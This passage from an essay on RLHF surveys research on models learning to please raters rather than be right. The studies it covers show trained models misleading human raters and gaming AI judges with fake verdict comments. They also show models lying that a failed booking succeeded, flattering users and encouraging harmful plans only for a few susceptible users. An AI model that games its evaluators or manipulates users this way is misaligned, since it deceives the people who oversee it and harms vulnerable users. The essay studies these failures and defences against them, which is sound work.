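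The researchers traced this to the code. To fit the stories into training, it cut them off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still held enough information to settle the questions, the answer was no for roughly 87% of them. The reward model was never given the story. A model trained this way can't learn to be right and isn't penalized for being wrong, so it can only improve how its argument sounds.

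Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they put the shortened stories back and kept their other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

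Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They pointed out that cutting off long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. They also wrote that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

The critique is convincing about the training. A developer who lets the model and the reward model see the whole task should expect a much smaller effect than 24 points, and perhaps none on questions this easy. But the critique covers only one of the three set-ups and doesn't undermine the human results. Wen's raters could see the passage and had a financial stake in the verdict, yet they accepted up to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. So the experiment remains good evidence that a transcript from a small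 model can fool careful strangers, but is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such transcripts. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how far training on hired raters' judgements makes models act on it.

The reply also has some merit. On a reading test, it is unrealistic that the rater can't check the answer and the model can't find it, but this is more realistic on a hard legal or scientific question.

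### Length, citations and layout

Large collections of votes show which features people reward when nobody has rigged the task. Researchers usually measure this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,\Delta z),$$

where $\Delta z$ is the difference between the two replies in some feature, such as length, on a standardised scale, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. With $\gamma = 0$ the feature makes no difference.

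In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Length had a weight of 0.334, which means that between replies from two equally strong models, a reply one unit longer on the model's scale would win about 58% of the time. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, which gives a win rate of about 55% for a one-unit difference. The team also checked, in a sample of some 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273.

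These are correlations, and a longer answer may be a better one. Voters cared less than half as much about length when they only wanted a fact looked up, which suggests they used some judgment. Their response to irrelevant citations is harder to defend, since these seem to have helped an answer almost as much as relevant ones. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes the number of citations as having an almost decisive effect on votes for literature reviews, and reports that answers citing a few well-chosen papers often lost to answers citing many.

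Other features affect people less than their reputation suggests. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of replies and chose the version with headings, bullets and bold type 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from no preference with so few verdicts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human annotators preferred sycophantic replies about half the time. Flattery seems to have more effect on the person being flattered. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, it was the AI advisers' tactic most associated with changing someone's mind.

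### AI judges

Developers increasingly have another language model do the rating. Text often sways these AI judges more than it sways people, even when they start afresh on each transcript and so can't have a relationship with the model they rate. This suggests that relationships aren't the main problem.

On the same 30 pairs in *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 points more often than the humans did. One judge, Gemini Pro, chose it 97% of the time. The AI evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time and favored vague answers more strongly than people did.

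Some models used as judges are also biased towards longer answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found this preference to be strong in general-purpose models such as Gemma and Qwen, but almost absent in Skywork, a model built specifically for judging. Adding an instruction meant to stop the judges favouring length left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged.

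A confident tone can persuade language models too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a casual, self-assured rebuttal from the user persuaded models to change their answers 84.5% of the time, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. It recommends that users open a new session and present the disagreement as something to evaluate. This is roughly rater-user separation, with a fresh copy of the model as the outside rater.

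Judges have these biases before anyone trains a model to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on every solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The team knew the correct answers but used them only for evaluation.

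The model got better at maths at first, but then its accuracy began to fall while its reward kept rising. It had started adding comments to its solutions as if the judge had written them, adopting an authoritative tone and declaring problems flawed. Fake commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

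This bears on the dispute over Wen's experiment, because nobody had hidden anything from this judge. It saw the whole problem and could solve about two-thirds of such problems by itself, yet the model learned to game it. A human rater would surely notice a solution that contained its own favourable verdict, so this trick wouldn't work on people. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against one AI judge could learn to write outputs that deceived other, stronger ones.

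### More time and better raters

Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to say how much it would help, since Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits. More time must help somewhat on QuALITY, because people without a limit set the answer key. But it is little use to raters who lack the facts. The judgements behind the task-specific reward model also came from people with no time limit, but they couldn't read the whole story, and training on their judgements misled later raters about as badly as training on Chatbot Arena votes did.

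A rater who looks up an answer's claims can still be misled. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them that the model was right most of the time, and let them research its claims online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Giving some participants a research guide written by the same model made no overall difference.

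Expertise has clearer benefits. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers to compare answers to scientific questions. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour's training. Zhao and Zhang's team fitted the votes with the same kind of model that Miroyan's team had used. Here are the two sets of weights side by side.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (researchers) |
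|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

The researchers gave length less than half the weight that the public did and almost ignored the number of citations. They marked answers down for bad citations, which the public had rewarded. When Hou and colleagues reanalysed about 12,000 of the researchers' comparisons, separating the number of citations from their variety, the effect of length was no longer statistically significant. More citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points per standard deviation, and a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8.

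Expertise doesn't explain the whole gap. SciArena strips out formatting and gives both models the same papers to work from, which leaves fewer superficial features to impress raters. Its questions are also different.

Experts and crowdworkers also disagree when they rate qualities such as empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and that their agreement with the experts was low (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect). A developer who relies on a general crowd to rate sympathetic replies will probably get higher scores than experts would give.

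### Tools, critics and checkable answers

Raters without expertise can judge more accurately when they have help finding the relevant evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on legal paperwork. Reviewers decided whether court filings met a list of requirements, such as proof of the debtor's address, and some had an AI assistant that cited the passages relevant to each requirement. With the assistant, reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and 47% and 48% fewer on two others, and they took 24% to 34% less time. Such citations save raters from searching the whole file and can be checked in seconds.

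An AI critic that looks for faults can also help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that such critics help people spot flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems, so a rater has to question the critique as well as the original text.

Debate is a more thorough version of the same idea. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Another of Recchia's experiments tested a weak form of debate with 192 participants. People who first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers did better when the model's own answer was wrong, but they did no better overall.

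Full debates did better in a larger experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about little-known technologies. They selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim over three short rounds, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, which is closer to what a rater in RLHF gets, accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

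The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 57.6% is still not very good on a question with two options. Groups using a weighted vote did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues built debate into training. A second copy of the model, the critic, attacked each maths solution before the judge ruled on it, and its reward was the share of the votes that the solution lost. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined without the critic, but it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer when the critic was included. Rewarding the model directly for correct final answers, with no judge, raised accuracy to 77.3%. By this measure, debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost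 by relying on a judge's opinion.

The more practical gain is probably that accuracy stopped collapsing. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs it won nearly every time by writing at length, until the team limited it to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge it bluffed and invented quotations, though letting the first model reply undid some of the damage. Gaming developed faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, as in most human rating, than when it saw only one.

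Checkable answers are the most reliable remedy where they exist, because a model can't sway a test suite or an answer key by making a good impression. But even in mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and in Wen's programming task, the model learned to pass the two easiest tests with broken programs. Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it considerably harder for those requests to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or sycophantic.

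## What separating raters from users removes from the reward

When a stranger, rather than the user, rates a transcript, the user's history with the model no longer affects the score, but the score still depends on a person reading the transcript. Writing the reward as a formula shows which parts of it this change removes and which remain.

### The two parts of a reply's reward

Suppose a user has a series of sessions with a model, numbered from 0, and the model writes one reply in each. Let $c_t$ be the transcript of session $t$, and let $j_t$ be the state of whoever judges it, meaning everything about that person that affects their verdict. The score depends on both:

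$$s_t = V(c_t, j_t).$$

The user's own state, $\theta_t$, depends on where they started and on every reply they have received since:

$$\theta_t = f(\theta_0, y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If an episode covers session 0 and the next $H$ sessions, training adds up all the scores. To find how much of the total the first reply is responsible for, compare it with a plain reply. Let $j_k'$ be the state the judge would have been in at session $k$ if the model had given the plain reply instead. If the later transcripts stay the same, the first reply earns

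$$R(y_0) = V(c_0, j_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\big[V(c_k, j_k) - V(c_k, j_k')\big].$$

The direct term, $V(c_0, j_0)$, is this transcript's score. The sum is the delayed term, the difference the reply makes to the judge's later scores.

When the user is the judge, $j_k = \theta_k$, which depends on $y_0$, so the delayed term can be large. When a separate rater is the judge, $j_k$ is the state of somebody who never received $y_0$. The plain reply would have left that person in the same state, so $j_k = j_k'$ and every bracket is zero. The reply may have changed the user as much as ever, but the person it changed is not the person scoring. The direct term remains, although a different person now supplies it. (A changed user may also write different messages, which a separate rater will read. Holding the later transcripts fixed leaves this out.)

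In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result. A system can have an incentive to change a person only if the causal diagram contains the path described earlier, from the system's actions through that change to the reward. This is true whatever numerical values are used. A path makes the incentive possible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

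Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses posts to show people and earns reward when they click. Posts affect users' opinions, which in turn affect their clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system might earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Users' opinions may still change, but the changes no longer affect the reward.

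The reward model in RLHF does a similar job. As long as developers keep it fixed during a training run, nothing the chat model writes can change how it scores later replies. But Everitt and colleagues also require the predictions to reflect what the user would have clicked on before any posts changed their opinions. A reward model trained on ratings from people who have used a chatbot for a year will learn whatever tastes they acquired in that year and reward replies that suit those tastes. Ratings from contractors who haven't used the chatbot before won't reflect tastes acquired that way.

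*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a formal method related to separating raters from users. The system learns from feedback on an action drawn independently of the one it takes. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore doesn't raise its own score, provided the corruption affects all scores equally.

### Short episodes are a separate cut

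The delayed term also vanishes when $H = 0$, no matter who the judge is, because there are no later sessions to add up. A user who has grown fond of the model may rate it more generously next week, but if the episode ends after one reply, next week's rating doesn't count towards the reward for that reply.

Separating raters from users stops the user's changed state from affecting the scores, while a short episode leaves later scores out of the total. Either one alone is enough to remove the delayed term. The InstructGPT project used both, with contractors as raters and episodes that lasted one reply.

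Some invented scores show how the two cuts differ. Suppose a user asks what the model thinks of their business plan, and the model could write one of three replies:

- A plain, honest reply scores 0.60 with both the user and an outside rater.
- A flattering reply scores 0.65 with the user and 0.55 with the outsider. It also raises the user's scores by 0.03 in each of their next ten sessions.
- A reply with fabricated evidence scores 0.75 with both, because neither checks it.

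The table omits the later sessions' ordinary scores because they are the same whichever reply the model gives. Bold marks the winner in each cell.

| | Single reply | Long horizon (ten more sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| User rates | Plain 0.60; flattering 0.65; fabricated **0.75** | Plain 0.60; flattering **0.95**; fabricated 0.75 |
| Separate rater | Plain 0.60; flattering 0.55; fabricated **0.75** | Plain 0.60; flattering 0.55; fabricated **0.75** |

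Flattery gets the highest reward only when the user rates and the episode is long, where it gets $0.65 + 10 \times 0.03 = 0.95$. Fabrication gets the highest reward in the other three combinations of rater and episode length. A developer worried about flattery could shorten the episodes or bring in outside raters, but either change would give fabrication the highest reward. For the honest reply to get the highest reward, the developer would need a judge who catches the fabrication.

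The two cuts affect flattery differently, though. With a short episode and the user as rater, flattery still beats honesty by 0.05, but with an outside rater it loses by 0.05 because the outsider isn't the person being flattered. That part of the advantage of outside raters depends on them disliking flattery, and the human annotators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* showed no sign of disliking it.

### How much the delayed term matters

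In this example, flattery starts 0.10 behind fabrication and gains 0.03 per session, so it overtakes fabrication in the fourth session after the first. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the AI could ever get from the unchanged person, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change them, however much that lowers the scores at first.

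In one example of the trade-off, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100 because he doesn't want to see it. Once he believes in them, he scores each one at +100, so converting him gives the AI a positive total reward in any episode longer than two steps.

Training methods often give later rewards less weight, which weakens this effect. If each session counted half as much as the one before, the ten gains of 0.03 would add up to just under 0.03. The reward for flattery would then be about 0.68, and fabrication would get the higher reward in all four cells.

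The delayed term can also be negative. Kirk's participants slowly tired of the friendlier models. If users tired of flattery in the same way and took 0.03 off the reward in each later session, flattery would earn only 0.35 over the long horizon and come last. Fabrication would also earn less if the user found out and, like the students Jones and colleagues studied, trusted the model less afterwards.

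For this reason, longer episodes can sometimes discourage bad behaviour. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system will always choose clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further. They note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Separating raters from users removes these penalties along with the rewards. A contractor who reads one transcript won't come back three weeks later, angry that the figures were made up. They also won't come back grateful for unwelcome advice that turned out to be right, so the model loses the reward for trust it has earned.

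### The delayed term in recommender systems and chatbots

The clearest demonstrations come from recommender systems, because researchers can simulate users and control how they change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a system to make 30 political recommendations to a simulated user. At each step, the system chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned reward for clicks. The researchers assumed, based on studies of social media, that seeing content from the opposing side makes people more partisan.

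A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduced expected clicks by 0.3. But it also raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the episode identifying the user's politics and the second quarter showing mainly articles from the other side. It then got its clicks by showing articles the user agreed with. It learned to polarise every type of user except the centrist.

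Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting its influence on users if it behaves differently than it would have after the same training in a world where its recommendations didn't change anyone. Developers could use the same comparison to test separation, by training one model with the delayed term and one without it and comparing their behavior.

How good such a system looks depends on which of the user's preferences it is judged by. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports another simulation, in which a system trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 and a short-sighted one scored 5.71, judged by each user's preferences at the time. The long-run system did worse when judged by the users' original preferences, or by the ones they would have developed naturally.

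It is less clear whether today's training methods can exploit distant rewards in conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training language models over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful than those trained over one or two. The researchers attribute this to their method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

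Slingshot AI has used long-horizon user feedback in a real product, a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how a user would respond to each reply, such as whether they would agree, gain an insight or return within a certain number of days. The team then used a weighted sum of these predictions to choose replies.

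In simulated conversations, choosing replies by the return predictions alone increased predicted retention only about half as much as using a mix of 26 signals. The candidate replies barely differed in their predicted effect on whether someone would come back days later, so these predictions gave little basis for choosing between them. Rewarding user agreement alone worked almost as well as the mix. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people opening up less, not feeling better. They trust their simulator to rank the options but not to measure how much they differ.

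The team released a version trained on the mix, which also rewarded signs of therapeutic progress. In a three-week test with about 6,700 real users in each group, this version increased the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points.

If the simulation is right, a chatbot can become good at bringing people back by learning to make users agree with it. This produces a signal straight away, so the chatbot doesn't have to learn from distant rewards, and shortening the episodes would not remove the signal.

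### Why flattery can pay in a single reply

When users rate responses, the person being flattered gives the score. The 0.65 in the table doesn't depend on a later session, only on the user enjoying the compliment. Williams and colleagues found that models could learn extreme agreement with simulated users from conversations of one or two turns.

Training can also reward today's flattery for the effects of earlier flattery. If a model flatters its users in every session, the people who rate today's flattery are in a good mood partly because of last week's. A training method that treats each rating separately may attribute that mood to today's flattery.

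*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this kind of mistake in a simple game. In each round, an agent either cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on its current move and its previous one. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in that round but lowered it by a full point in the next. An agent trained only on immediate rewards should always defect. But in three of five runs with one standard method, the agent settled into cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating seemed to bring more reward than it did.

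Asking users to choose between two replies avoids part of this problem. If general goodwill adds an amount $b$ to both scores, it makes no difference to the Bradley–Terry model, because

$$(r_A + b) - (r_B + b) = r_A - r_B.$$

When a rater compares two replies from the same AI, goodwill toward the AI applies to both and cancels out. A thumbs-up rates only one reply, so the goodwill still affects the rating. Neither method removes the effect of an acquired taste for flattery, because that taste favours the more flattering reply.

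Long-term incentives can also return when developers choose between models. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of short-sighted agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups often learned to cooperate, even though no agent was trained to look beyond the current round. A company makes a similar selection if it trains on single replies but keeps whichever version brings more users back after a month.

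Their proposed remedy resembles separation. They moved each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation down to roughly its original level in most versions of the game, but the remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### What the model can learn about its judge

Separation also prevents the model from tailoring its replies to an individual judge. In conversation, users reveal their opinions, their worries and how much they know. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

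Suppose a manipulative tactic raises the score by 0.30 with one person in ten and lowers it by 0.05 with everyone else. (These numbers are also invented.) If the model can't tell who is who, using the tactic on everyone changes its average score by

$$0.1 \times 0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.05 = -0.015,$$

so training discourages it. If the model can recognise the susceptible people and use the tactic only on them, its average score rises by 0.03. Without that knowledge, the tactic pays only if more than one person in seven is susceptible.

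A model can also adjust to a user during the conversation. If the user ignores a compliment, it can try reassurance. If they object to a claim, it can back down. By the end, the model may have shaped the whole conversation around the person who will rate it. A separate rater gives it no such signals, because they read the transcript only afterwards. The model will still respond to the user, but this helps its score only if the rater likes the result. For example, giving in to a mistaken objection may seem weak to the rater even if it pleases the user.

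Lengthening the conversation does little to change which tricks work on a reader. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scored the replies in both cases. The chat model learned some of the same tricks either way, such as asking several questions at once and presenting them as a list of options. This fits the bottom row of the table, where the same reply wins whether the episode is short or long.

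Here is what separation cuts and what it leaves.

| Way to raise the score | When the user rates | When a separate rater does |
|---|---|---|
| Making the judge fonder, more dependent or easier to please over time | Works if the episode covers later sessions | Cut |
| Learning what this particular judge likes | Works | Cut, except for what raters like on average |
| Adjusting to the judge's reactions during the conversation | Works | Cut |
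| Complimenting the user | Works | Works only if outsiders like reading it |
| Inventing evidence, sounding confident, adding length | Works | Works |

### Dependence without a reward for it

Separating raters from users removes the reward for making users dependent, but users may still become dependent as a side effect. When a student asks for help with an essay, the model could write the whole essay or ask questions that help the student write it. A contractor comparing the two replies may well prefer the finished essay because it is more complete, which rewards the model for writing it. After a year of finished essays, the student may struggle to write one alone.

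Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They think this is often better, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But it also means that when the delayed term is zero, the reward doesn't fall as users become more dependent.

A developer could add a limit of its own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting both how fast and how far a system may shift someone's preferences. If $d_t$ measures the shift at step $t$, the rule is roughly

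$$d_t \le \delta_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t d_t \le B,$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest shift allowed in one step and $B$ is the total allowed over the whole period. The right limits would depend on the use. For an educational system, the proposal suggests comparison with a human tutor.

To apply such a rule, the developer would have to measure how users change over time, which contractors can't do from separate transcripts. The limits would also be hard to choose. Carroll and colleagues considered a strict version, in which people must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only policy that met this standard was to do nothing. Such a standard would rule out a good tutor or a useful therapy chatbot.

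## What happens when users' own ratings are the reward

If separating raters from users keeps something harmful out of the reward, using users' own ratings should bring it back. The earlier made-up examples suggest that flattery should then earn more reward than honesty, even in single replies, and that a model that can tell its users apart should save its worst tactics for those who reward them. Williams and colleagues trained models on user ratings in simulation, and OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT.

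### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training, to please users. Using real people would have been expensive and, given the topics, hard to justify, so other language models played the users and rated each reply as those users would. In each round, the team collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labeled the highest-rated ones thumbs-up and the lowest-rated ones thumbs-down, and trained the model on these labels. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs data because it can learn from individually rated replies without comparing pairs.

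The team designed four kinds of conversation, with 28 variations and 128,000 different openings between them. None lasted longer than two turns.

| Conversation | Turns | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with tips |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Hearing nothing about the booking tool's error | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
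| Advice on a risky step | 2 | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, and its safety training often discouraged the replies that would earn the most reward. KTO only reinforces the better-rated part of what the model happens to write, and has no special way of searching for new tactics. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers, and it became more extreme as training went on. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

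An outside rater would have helped with some of this. A contractor who read a therapy conversation in which the chatbot recommended drugs would very probably mark it down, since the contractor isn't the one who wants them. In the booking conversations, users couldn't see the booking tool fail, and an outsider who read only the messages would also believe the model's false claim that the booking had succeeded. A rater would need the tool's log to catch the lie. The model also discouraged users from booking with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which an outsider might well mistake for helpfulness.

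### Two users in a hundred

In the first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the team made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice and left a small group who rewarded encouragement. The background text in each conversation hinted at the kind of user, for example by suggesting that the person was gullible or depended too much on their AI therapist, or that they were independent and made their own decisions.

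Even when only 2% of users could be gamed, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Any consistent difference between the two groups was enough for the model to tell them apart, even if the hints about users didn't mention gullibility.

The made-up tactic from the last section raised scores by 0.30 among susceptible people. Targeting it at 2% of users would raise the average score by only 0.006, but nothing in the reward offsets this small gain, because the other 98% never see the tactic.

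Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models, and even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of therapy users had been gameable, there was no difference in scores. Standard tests don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, though nobody planted this one.

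The experiment's main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers claim only that a few people might rate as these users did, not that typical people would, and the 2% result means a few could be enough. They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do extremely harmful things happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but there are very few such cases, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable users to begin with.

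### Safety data and an outside veto

One of the two remedies the team tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model's behaviour in therapy conversations improved little. Its scores on the public tests did improve, which could leave a developer worse off by hiding the problem.

The other remedy used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations so that the model being trained wouldn't learn from them as successes. The researchers tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a longer one with written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

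In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, yet the trained model still produced them. It had apparently learned from the borderline cases that got through and taken the same behavior further.

Such a veto is much weaker than separation. The outsider can reject conversations, but users' ratings still determine which of the remaining ones the model should imitate. If users like encouragement, the highest-rated of these will tend to be the ones that came closest to being vetoed.

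### No time to form a relationship

None of the simulated users got to know the chatbot. Some of the therapy users depended on it too much, but they did so from the start, so the model learned to recognise dependence without having any opportunity to create it. This is partly why Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which earlier work had used. They thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values.

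The conversations about risky steps come closest to testing a delayed effect. If the chatbot persuaded a user to try something and the user enjoyed it, the user could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This is the delayed term of the earlier formula with a horizon of one step, and the researchers call the set-up unrealistic. Their attempts at longer horizons failed because training became unstable. The simulations are therefore good evidence that training on user ratings can lead a model to flatter users and target certain ones, but almost no evidence about whether it would lead a model to cultivate a relationship over months.

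### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's instructions that Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

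Some algebra shows how this could happen without anyone at the company wanting more flattery. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a main signal and a user signal:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}.$$

If a flattering reply gains $g$ on the user signal and loses $\ell$ on the main one, it earns more than an honest reply when

$$w > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

In the business-plan example, users gave flattery an extra 0.05 and outsiders took 0.05 off, so flattery would win once users supplied more than half of the reward. For a user who loved flattery enough to add 0.45, it would win at just over a tenth. A small weight on thumbs may therefore protect the average user while still rewarding a model for flattering the keenest ones. (OpenAI's explanation gives no weights, so nobody outside the company can say how near the line it was.)

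OpenAI also relied partly on users' opinions to decide whether to release the update. It had run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The results were good, but if training has taught a model to win approval, a test that measures approval is a poor way to detect the problem.

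Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its positive metrics than to the testers' impressions and released the model. It now says this was the wrong call and has committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

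The testers who noticed what users missed had themselves spent a lot of time talking with the model. They differed from ordinary users in their experience and in what OpenAI had asked them to look for. OpenAI's automated evaluations, which don't depend on how a user feels, mostly looked good too, because none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI has not reported training the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so the episode can't show that the signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, hedged with words like "likely". Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The explanation also leaves unclear whether the ratings came from people with long attachments to ChatGPT or from people who would have liked the flattery on their first day.

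### What Claude's users rated highly

Anthropic also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used these ratings to examine whether people approve of conversations that could harm them.

The researchers define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show this directly, so the team mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives were spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

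Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

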